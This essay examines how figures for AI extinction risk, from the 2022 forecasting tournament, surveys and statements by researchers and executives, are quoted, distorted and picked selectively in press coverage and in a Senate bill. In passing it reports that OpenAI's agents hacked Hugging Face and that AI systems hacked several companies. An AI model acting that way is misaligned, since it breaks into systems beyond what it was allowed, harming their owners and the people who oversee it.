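The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Just over half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next, the organisers combined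 the teams so that superforecasters and specialists had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, writing more than five million words in total.

The organisers could not reward correct predictions of extinction, because no one would be alive to receive the prize. For questions about years after 2030, they therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for accurately predicting each other's forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

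Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts below. Extinction means that AI reduces the human population to fewer than 5,000. Catastrophe means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
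| Extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

These medians come from 88 superforecasters but only 29 or 30 AI experts, so one or two more experts at either extreme could have shifted the experts' 3% median.

### How far the group moves the figure

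The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The choice of outcome matters almost as much, since the median for catastrophe is 5.6 times the median for extinction among superforecasters and four times among experts. If an advocate of regulation cites a 12% chance of AI catastrophe and an opponent cites a 0.38% chance of AI extinction, their figures differ 32-fold but come from the same tournament.

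The choice of group and the choice of outcome can also nearly cancel out. The superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe is close to the experts' 3% for extinction, so a reader who overlooked the different outcomes might conclude that the groups roughly agree.

The size of the disagreement also depends on how it is measured. As a ratio, the gap between the groups is larger for extinction by 2100 than for catastrophe, but in percentage points it is much larger for catastrophe (almost ten points, against less than three for extinction). Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that ratios matter more when someone multiplies a probability by the cost of a disaster, and percentage points matter more when a policy aims to keep the risk below a fixed level.

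Individual forecasters disagreed by much more than the factor of eight between the group medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* pools the forecasts of all 163 participants who answered the question about AI causing extinction by 2100, and expresses them as a risk per year. When these are converted back to probabilities for the whole period, the middle 90% of the answers above zero run from about one in a million to 37%, with a median of about 1%. Seven people answered exactly zero, six of them superforecasters. Much of the spread is within each group. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers ran from around one in a thousand to near certainty, and the 3% attributed to AI experts is the median of that range of answers.

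After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The 2200 estimate equals the AI experts' headline figure. An advocate could accurately write that superforecasters see a 3% chance of extinction if the same sentence said that this estimate assumes AGI by 2070 and extends to 2200.

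A passage from the tournament's report, which Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reproduces, compares the 1% forecast under the condition with 0.38%, making it about 2.6 times as high. But not everyone answered the later survey, and the superforecasters who did had a median of 0.225% in the tournament, so their estimate more than quadrupled. Part of that rise may come from the wording, because the later question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked about "human extinction" without limiting the cause to AI, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1%.

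### Who quotes which group

Advocates have an obvious reason to quote the specialists, and opponents to quote the superforecasters. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, was frank about the temptation to choose a group by its estimates. Rodriguez had been excited to learn what superforecasters thought because of their skill with probabilities. But their estimates turned out to be lower than Rodriguez's own on some risks, which "made me want to backtrack" and give the specialists more weight. Rodriguez was rightly suspicious of this reaction, since a reason for trusting one group is much more convincing if the person held it before seeing the numbers.

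Scott Alexander's article in Astral Codex Ten shows how someone worried about AI can disagree with both groups and still report their median estimates. Alexander had put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33%. He considers whether bad incentives or foolish participants could explain the medians, and rejects both explanations. He then lowers his estimate to between 20% and 25%, while admitting that the tournament could justify 5% at most, or perhaps 10% after allowing for recent events. Readers may find this stubborn, but they can see which evidence he is overruling.

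Someone who needs a number for a calculation can also use both groups' forecasts. Rodriguez described a study by the economist Matt Clancy of whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh its dangers, in which the results changed a great deal depending on which group's forecasts he used. Karger thought showing this was the most useful thing anyone could do with the forecasts.

Citing only the AI experts' 3% or only the superforecasters' 0.38% is selective. Two more of the superforecasters' answers are relevant if an opponent cites the 0.38% and then argues that AI deserves little attention. They considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction by 2100 among those the tournament asked about, about five times as likely as nuclear war. They also gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts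 to prevent such disasters.

Opponents can fairly reply that superforecasters worry more about nuclear war than about AI, provided the claim is about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity and not about extinction. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. After the tournament, they also divided an imaginary $50 billion among these dangers, assuming that nobody was yet spending anything on them, and gave more to nuclear risk than to AI.

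Early in the interview, Karger, an organiser, correctly gives the median estimates of AI extinction risk as 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters. Later he recalls them, with an "I think", as 6% and 1%, which were the medians for extinction from any cause. Nothing suggests that the slip was deliberate, but a writer who quoted only the later passage would double the specialists' estimate and nearly triple the superforecasters'.

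### The check on near-term forecasts

By mid-2025, the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and they published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Advocates can take some support from the questions about AI. Three concerned scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and a fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

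| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters clearly underestimated AI. But an advocate who cites their 9.7% should add that the specialists averaged less than 25%, so the results surprised the specialists too. The four questions are also not fully independent. Someone who wrongly expected AI to improve slowly would probably have missed all of them, so the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

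The groups did about equally well over all 38 questions, but the specialists made larger errors on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which brought their forecasts closer to the outcome only in AI. An opponent of regulation could cite the climate errors to argue that specialists tend to expect too much of new technology, though two fields are too few to establish a pattern.

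Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their long-run risk estimates, which is the most important result for anyone choosing between 3% and 0.38%. If the more accurate forecasters had been consistently more or less worried than the others, there would be some reason to move towards their view. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks therefore doesn't show that their extinction forecast is too low, nor do the equal overall scores show that it is right. The short-range questions also don't directly measure skill at predicting very rare events.

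Superforecasters who underestimated AI's progress may still have underestimated its dangers too. When they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose to only 1%, which gives a rough idea of how much expecting faster progress would change their estimates. Most of their disagreement with the specialists therefore seems to be about what powerful AI would do, which benchmark scores don't test.

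The forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten tried to adjust for this using Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The estimated risk of an AI catastrophe there had risen from 6% to 15% in about a year, and the same proportional rise would take the XPT superforecasters' catastrophe estimate to about 5%. However, the institute contacted a few participants again in May 2023, and most had not changed their minds. A writer who quotes the 0.38% extinction estimate today should at least give the year, because "superforecasters say" implies that the estimate is current.

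Opponents have an accuracy argument too. The fifth of participants with the best reciprocal scores gave much lower estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. Calling these the views of "the most accurate experts" would be misleading, because the scores measure how well people guessed what others would say, and the top group of AI experts had five members. Hadshar notes that superforecasters owed their higher scores to predicting each other well, perhaps because they are a small community who have often discussed forecasts together.

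### Who took part and who stayed away

The usual reason for discounting specialists is that people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. The XPT offers some evidence for this. According to the tournament's report, as quoted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. But attending a meetup doesn't mean someone shares the movement's concern about AI, and the 42% figure covers experts in every field, so the share among AI experts could be higher or lower.

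Many specialists also dropped out before the end, 51% compared with 19% of superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement made the plausible but untested suggestion that a months-long argument about the end of the world is an odd commitment for a specialist, so those who joined may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

There is some doubt about how much the experts knew. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, recalled meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey saw only a small part of the tournament, so the observation isn't conclusive. Opponents of regulation can still use it to dismiss the 3%, while advocates can argue that the superforecasters never heard the best case for concern.

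Specialists and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Karger concluded that the specialists' higher estimates for AI must have a more specific explanation than general alarmism. But asteroid risk can be calculated from a long record of past strikes, and there is no such record for AI extinction. General outlook does seem to have mattered where participants had to rely on judgement, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks.

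Superforecasters also chose whether to take part. Three told Karger they were declining because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks weren't real. If others stayed away for the same reason, the 0.38% may be higher than the median for all superforecasters. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried specialists were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. If so, the 3% may be too low to represent specialist opinion.

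This kind of selection affects how well a median represents a wider group, but it doesn't show that the people in the sample are mistaken. Someone may enter AI safety because of a gloomy temperament or because the arguments are sound, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

### Groups gathered around a view

The institute later studied disagreement about AI risk by bringing together 22 people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group initially put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Because of how the participants were chosen, neither number shows how common those views are, but a writer could still take either from the study and attribute it to "forecasters" or "experts".

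The two groups' longer-range forecasts were much closer than the 250-fold gap suggests. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100 at around 90%. Over the next 1,000 years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a bad outcome from AI, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. Bad outcomes covered extinction and also the loss of at least half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. Opponents who cite the sceptics' 0.1% should therefore give its deadline, since those same people consider a disaster fairly likely in the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute has also announced a panel of experts who will forecast AI progress repeatedly, which should make it easier to notice when an old forecast is out of date.

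Participants can also select themselves. The audience at the Harvard event in March 2026 had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, their mean estimate on the question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. After the talk, the mean was 56.9%, and the median had risen from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

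The abstract of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the later median, 70%, first and the earlier one in the next sentence. Anyone who quoted only the 70% would be citing people who had just spent an hour at an event built around one side's book, although the moderator had raised counterarguments. Calling it "a Harvard survey" would also be misleading, because 64 of the 89 people who answered both times had no academic affiliation and four were undergraduates. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, only about 40% agreed.

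The paper discloses most of this. Besides self-selection, it mentions that about 180 people came but only some completed the surveys, and that the audience may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk. It names Soares and Greg Kestin, the moderator, as its two authors but does not list their involvement as a limitation. An advocate could cite the rise in the audience's estimates as evidence that people grow more worried once they hear the arguments. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject did become more worried. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two became less worried and none became more worried, though two people are too few to give an opponent much of a case.

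A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders has a similar limitation. Its respondents were attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on preventing such disasters. They gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nobody answered below 5%, which was the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

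The organisers warned that the respondents were self-selected and probably included many who had already decided that the risks were worth devoting their careers to. They also said that the results covered only the 59 people who had agreed to share their answers. A critic added that the summit had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had given them essays promoting some of its priorities before the survey. The organisers accepted that the event favoured people who were already concerned, but thought that many attendees had answered before reading much of the material.

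The summit's question asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause and didn't mention AI, so the fairest comparison in the XPT is with the specialists' 6% for extinction from all causes by 2100. The summit's figure is about four times as high, but it also includes disempowerment, and its respondents answered more than three years later. One of them put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A headline saying that AI safety leaders see a 25% chance of AI killing everyone would therefore get both the cause and the outcome wrong.

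## Personal estimates from company leaders and researchers

Company leaders and well-known researchers usually give their estimates on stage or on social media, where nobody specifies the outcome or the deadline, whereas participants in a survey or tournament all answer the same questions. One such estimate reached an enormous audience through an exchange in September 2026, and its wording began to change within a day.

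### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives express fears in private that they tone down for the press. He gave no probability in the posts that news outlets quoted.

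*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Hubinger used "we" for the belief that extinction is possible but gave the number as a personal estimate. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

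Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon. Marks wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The three colleagues agreed in public but did not describe quite the same outcome.

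Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In the blog post *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) points out that the two agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had written that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei had written in an essay on 12 September that pacing AI "does not mean halting model training". An advocate of a ban who cited Amodei's agreement without mentioning this difference would be citing selectively.

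PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026) reported more than 70 million views for Coxon's post on 9 September. Forlini (2026) reported over 150 million a day later, and paddo reported 169 million on 13 September. By comparison, Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026.

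These numbers count views, and one person can view a post several times. The summary of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, reports them as "100 million people". The views were also of Coxon's post, not Hubinger's reply, so they don't show how many people saw the 10%.

The headline of the same Fortune report overstates how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, and so how much he could have seen there. It says he quit in alarm at what he saw in "3 years of working at the lab", but Coxon had written that he spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. According to a Daily Caller report that paddo cites, he joined Anthropic only in July 2026, so he was there for ten weeks at most. (paddo's own heading says four months, which doesn't fit that date.)

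### Why one person's number spreads

Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier warnings like Coxon's since 2023, including the July 2026 letter from more than 1,100 AI company employees. If the number of people behind a warning determined its effect, the letter should have had more effect than Coxon's message.

Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, told PBS that the resignation drew wide attention because Coxon was leaving the industry and because AI systems had recently hacked several companies. The paddo post attributes the attention to colleagues' agreement with Coxon, since senior staff had usually stayed silent after earlier resignations. Both explanations are plausible, but these factors all coincided in a single event, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

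The paddo post overstates the agreement by counting a call for "extreme caution" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the responses that confirmed Coxon's account. Maxwell's article links that phrase to an essay Pachocki had published earlier in the week, so it may not have been a response to Coxon. The Anthropic colleagues' agreement is evidence that the belief is common among safety staff there, but weaker evidence that it is correct, because people who work together share much of their information and many of their assumptions.

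A person's job title also affects how people interpret their probability estimates. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, assume that "10%" from an "alignment science lead" is an expert estimate. Hubinger does have relevant expertise and is well placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan for controlling superintelligence, but that knowledge is not a track record of forecasting disasters.

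Survey results are also harder to quote than personal estimates. An accurate sentence about the AI Impacts survey has to specify the statistic, the question, the group surveyed and the year. Hubinger's estimate fits into a headline with his employer's name, though neither his title nor the brevity makes the estimate more accurate.

### How the wording changed

On PBS the day after the posts, Ramkumar said that one of Anthropic's top scientists had written "we think" there is a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which presented a personal estimate as a collective one. A few minutes later the presenter, Geoff Bennett, apparently credited the number to Coxon, using the words "when he says that there's a roughly 10 percent chance".

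Maxwell's article quotes the reply correctly but summarises it as a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans "without proper safeguards". Hubinger wrote *over* 10% and attached no such condition. The condition makes the estimate less alarming, because readers may assume that safeguards will be in place. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, weakens the estimate further by opening with researchers who acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of extinction in the next decade, a phrase that would also describe a one-in-a-billion chance. A summary of Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, gives no probability and says that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade".

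The deadline caused the most confusion. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, and the blog *ChatGPT Is Eating the World* reasonably gave this as 2030 in its headline about the resignation. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which runs to 2036. But Axios' first report said that all three researchers were warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

Shendruk's critique of p(doom) restated Hubinger's estimate as a chance of destruction by 2030, and may have combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number in the same way. The summary of the paddo post also does this, putting the estimate at "over 10% this decade", although the body quotes it correctly. If the risk were spread evenly over ten years, a 10% chance would come to a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the mistake would more than double the risk for that period. This makes Hubinger's claim look more extreme, which suits a critic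 who thinks such claims are absurd, but an honest mix-up of two posts explains the mistake just as well.

Hubinger also judged the risk from current models to be low, but feared that later systems could improve themselves until they became dangerous. McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, and Maxwell reported both views on 9 September. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for more attention to extinction risk, also mentioned the low-risk judgement that month in its newsletter, *AISN #81*. The much-quoted reply does not contain that judgement, which is probably why the paddo post and Axios' longer article on the extinction debate leave it out.

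Citing Hubinger's 10% without the low risk from today's models is a smaller fault than it may seem. Hubinger held both views at once, so the low current risk is not a reason to lower the 10%, though it does show where Hubinger thinks the danger lies. An advocate who used the 10% to argue for withdrawing chatbots already on sale would need to mention the low current risk, and an opponent who cited that low risk to argue against rules for future systems would need to mention the 10%.

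### The original statements

Most personal estimates contain less information than Hubinger's. The table lists Hubinger's estimate alongside the figures the press cites most often, which come from Scribner's article and Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade | None | September 2026 |
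| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | September 2025 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Reports differ | None quoted | None quoted | August 2026 |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "P(doom)", undefined | None quoted | None quoted | Not given |
| Yann LeCun | No number | "P(doom)", undefined | None quoted | None quoted | Not given |

Hinton gave his 10–20% estimate in an interview with CNN, where he also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Axios' article on the extinction debate describes the figure as the chance of human extinction, so its readers could think that it excluded disasters with survivors. Lichtenberg describes it as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe" and mentions it in an account of Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, so readers of that article could think that the estimate was three years old.

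Musk's estimate varies by source. Axios reported in 2025 that he had put his p(doom) "as high as 20%", Scribner gives "around 20%", and Shendruk's table lists 10–30%. Without dates, nobody can tell whether Musk changed his mind or the writers chose different remarks. After his company xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said that AI would "most likely" be good. That is consistent with all three versions, since even a 30% chance of disaster leaves a good outcome more likely.

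LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who founded the company AMI Labs, agrees with Hinton that any number is a wild guess. He adds that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which ranks the two risks without giving a probability for either. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would probably have agreed with that ranking, since they thought a nuclear catastrophe much more likely than extinction from AI. An opponent of regulation who cites LeCun's sentence as "zero risk" goes beyond what it says, even if his view elsewhere comes close to zero.

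### What happened to Amodei's 25%

At an Axios event in Washington on 17 September 2025, Axios' chief executive, Jim VandeHei, asked Amodei for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

Amodei's two numbers, 25% and 75%, add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a future that is mediocre, or bad but bearable. He probably thinks such futures are possible and was roughly dividing all futures into good and bad. If so, the 25% must include many outcomes that people survive.

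Confusion about which outcome Amodei's estimate covers began with the first report. Axios quoted him accurately but explained p(doom) as the probability that things go wrong with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity", which readers could easily take as the outcome he had estimated. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes the phrase to include threats to societal systems, existential risks and badly misused AI. This broad reading is a sensible guess, but the article also calls the outcome a "society-ending disaster".

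Windows Central linked Amodei's 25% estimate to job losses and then described it as the chance "of AI dooming us all", a very different outcome. The article also said that Amodei believes there is a 75% chance that AI *won't* doom everyone. He had said there was a 75% chance of things going very well, which is a much more optimistic claim.

Scribner gives a lower range for Amodei's estimate, a 10–25% chance of "a catastrophic outcome". *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg interview from June 2026, applies the same range to "civilizational collapse", and Shendruk's table applies it to extinction. An advocate who wants the most alarming version can combine the upper number with the worst outcome and write that Anthropic's chief executive sees a 25% chance of human extinction. Amodei did not say that on stage in 2025, and quoting his phrase "really,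 really badly" avoids the problem.

### Lists of p(doom) values

Articles about p(doom) often print several people's estimates together. Shendruk's table has five entries: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (above 0%), Amodei (10–25%), Musk (10–30%), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (above 80%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (above 95%). Scribner's list has Musk, Amodei, Hinton, Roman Yampolskiy (99.99%) and LeCun, who is listed without a number. For other views, the article links to another list without mentioning that it is kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

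Neither Scribner nor Shendruk explains how they chose the names. Fame helps, as does having given a number in public. Selecting people who have given a number tends to exclude those who think the exercise is pointless, many of whom are sceptics. Giving a number doesn't guarantee inclusion either. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun and often warns about AI, appears in neither list.

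Scribner's list does not look like a random selection of researchers. Its four numerical estimates are all 10% or higher. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% when asked about extinction or disempowerment from any AI cause, so four respondents picked at random would all have done so only about one time in twenty. This doesn't make the people in the list wrong, but an average of their estimates should not be presented as expert opinion.

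Lists of resignations have a similar weakness. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) supports its case for taking the danger seriously by reporting that at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns. These departures can't show how common such concerns are without a count of equally informed people who stayed or left for other reasons. However, unlike survey answers, they can show that some people cared enough to give up a job.

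Scribner warns readers that people mean different outcomes by "doom", which is more than most articles do. But the list that follows mostly omits which meaning each person had in mind, so readers can't apply the warning.

The same article includes a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. The figure comes from the 2026 study of 272 experts, which defined catastrophe to include purely financial losses. Because the article's headline is "Here's how AI could kill us all", some readers will probably mistake the figure for an extinction forecast.

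Axios' article on the extinction debate groups together estimates of different outcomes. It says that influential figures have "echoed" Hubinger's position for years, citing estimates by Hinton, Musk and Amodei. It specifies extinction as the outcome only for Hinton, and gives no time frame for any of the three estimates. The estimates show that serious concern predated September 2026, but not that Hinton, Musk and Amodei shared Hubinger's estimate of extinction within ten years.

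Small differences between lists can hide large disagreements. Scribner's list gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives it as 99%. That is the difference between a one in 10,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe and a one in 100 chance. Altman's estimate of "above 0%" is almost uninformative, because nearly every sceptic could agree with it.

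### Warning, blunder or marketing

Axios reported that people read Hubinger's reply as a communications gaffe, as fear marketing before Anthropic's share sale, or as a safety alarm. These readings can overlap, since a sincere warning might embarrass an employer and still make its product sound powerful.

There is a little evidence that the reply was not a planned company message. In its official statement to CBS, as quoted by paddo, Anthropic praised "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", which is somewhat inconsistent with a senior employee's admission that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon did coordinate with the press. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before his first post, and three AI policy accounts shared it within 15 minutes of its appearance. This suggests Coxon wanted publicity, as most people who resign in public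 do, but it doesn't connect Anthropic to the publicity effort.

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes the fullest case for the marketing explanation. Serazio argues that companies with such high valuations must be selling extraordinarily powerful technology, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity. The warnings are therefore part of the sale, "intentional or not". The argument is stronger with that qualification because it doesn't depend on knowing what Coxon or Amodei privately wanted, but for the same reason it can't be used as evidence of dishonesty.

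The claim about effects needs evidence that extinction warnings attract customers or investors. Serazio studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. If companies believed that fear sold their products, one might expect their advertisements to use it. Investors could respond differently from customers, so this doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's share sale, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), doesn't settle it either, because investors had plenty of other reasons to buy and the warnings may have put some of them off.

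Serazio also recalls the open letter of March 2023, in which Musk and others called for a pause, and notes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment have followed. This history weakens a simple version of the marketing theory, because people were giving the same warnings long before Anthropic had shares to sell.

An earlier Fortune article (2026) described a January essay by Amodei as a marketing message as well as an "impassioned prophecy", because the safety measures he recommended also make Anthropic's models more attractive to businesses. It added that this did not make him insincere. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes a related accusation of "regulatory capture", meaning that companies use fear to shape rules in their favour. On PBS, Ramkumar replied that Coxon had left and so did not necessarily have anything to gain. Coxon reportedly left before his first shares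 vested. That is a good answer for Coxon, but Hubinger, who supplied the number, still worked at Anthropic.

A commercial interest is a reason to give someone's testimony less weight, but it isn't a basis for a different estimate. LeCun also has an AI company, so anyone who dismisses Hubinger's estimate because of Anthropic's share sale should be equally wary of LeCun's view.

### How critics choose what to answer

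Several critics responded to the people giving the estimate rather than to the estimate itself. Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" and stresses that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks. His short time there is relevant to his claims about what people at Anthropic say in private, but not to Hubinger's 10%, because Hubinger leads a research team there and did not need to rely on Coxon. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself", but this leaves out the academics who gave similar estimates in the AI Impacts survey.

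These writers do not necessarily oppose regulation. Shendruk, for example, is more concerned about AI's present harms. Opponents of regulation can still use the argument about who benefits, which lets them avoid discussing any estimate.

A writer can reject a conclusion and still report the number accurately. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) correctly reports Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10% chance of human extinction within the next decade, so readers can see what Franzen disagrees with. He then explains that he worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people.

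Opponents can also choose which scientists to quote. An opponent who cites only LeCun's remark about wild guesses leaves out Hinton, who also says the estimates are guesses but still gives 10–20%. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". An opponent could accurately quote the first half of that sentence and an advocate the second.

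## Figures used in hearings, bills and lobbying

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders put one of these personal estimates into a bill. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would halt construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI. The bill opens with "findings", which Congress would adopt if it passed the bill. The first finding lists statements and plans by ten well-known people, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a "10 to 20 percent chance" of wiping out humanity.

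The bill doesn't say what period this estimate covers, and it cites no lower estimate. This meets the test for selective citation, because the AI Impacts median of 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% were both public, and a senator who saw them would probably realise that Hinton is more worried than a typical researcher or forecaster.

Sanders did not choose the highest number available. The same list quotes Dario Amodei on jobs and on the power that AI will give humanity, but omits his 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which Axios had reported six months earlier. Hinton's is the only probability of disaster in the list, and six of the ten entries are about jobs. Under the bill, construction could resume only after new laws required federal approval of AI products, protected workers from displacement and kept data centres from raising electricity bills. The risk of extinction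 is relevant to only some of these conditions, so most of the argument for the bill does not depend on Hinton's number.

### One estimate in several versions

Sanders has also cited Hinton without the number, writing in the Wall Street Journal article *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that Hinton sees "a real chance" of AI wiping out humanity. The article does give percentages from opinion polls, including the 74% of Americans who think the government isn't doing enough to regulate AI. "A real chance" could mean 1% or 40%, so readers can't compare it with other estimates, but it doesn't make a guess look precise. Hinton himself calls such estimates wild guesses.

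Before a Senate briefing that Sanders organised in September 2026, Common Dreams reported Hinton's estimate as a 10–20% chance of human extinction "within three decades". That is a stronger claim than the one in the bill, which gives no deadline and so could describe a risk spread over centuries. A senator who read both might think Hinton had become more worried, but the two versions may well come from the same remark.

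The briefing was due to feature Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. All three had something relevant to tell senators, but none is known as a sceptic, and senators could not tell from the line-up how many other researchers share their concern.

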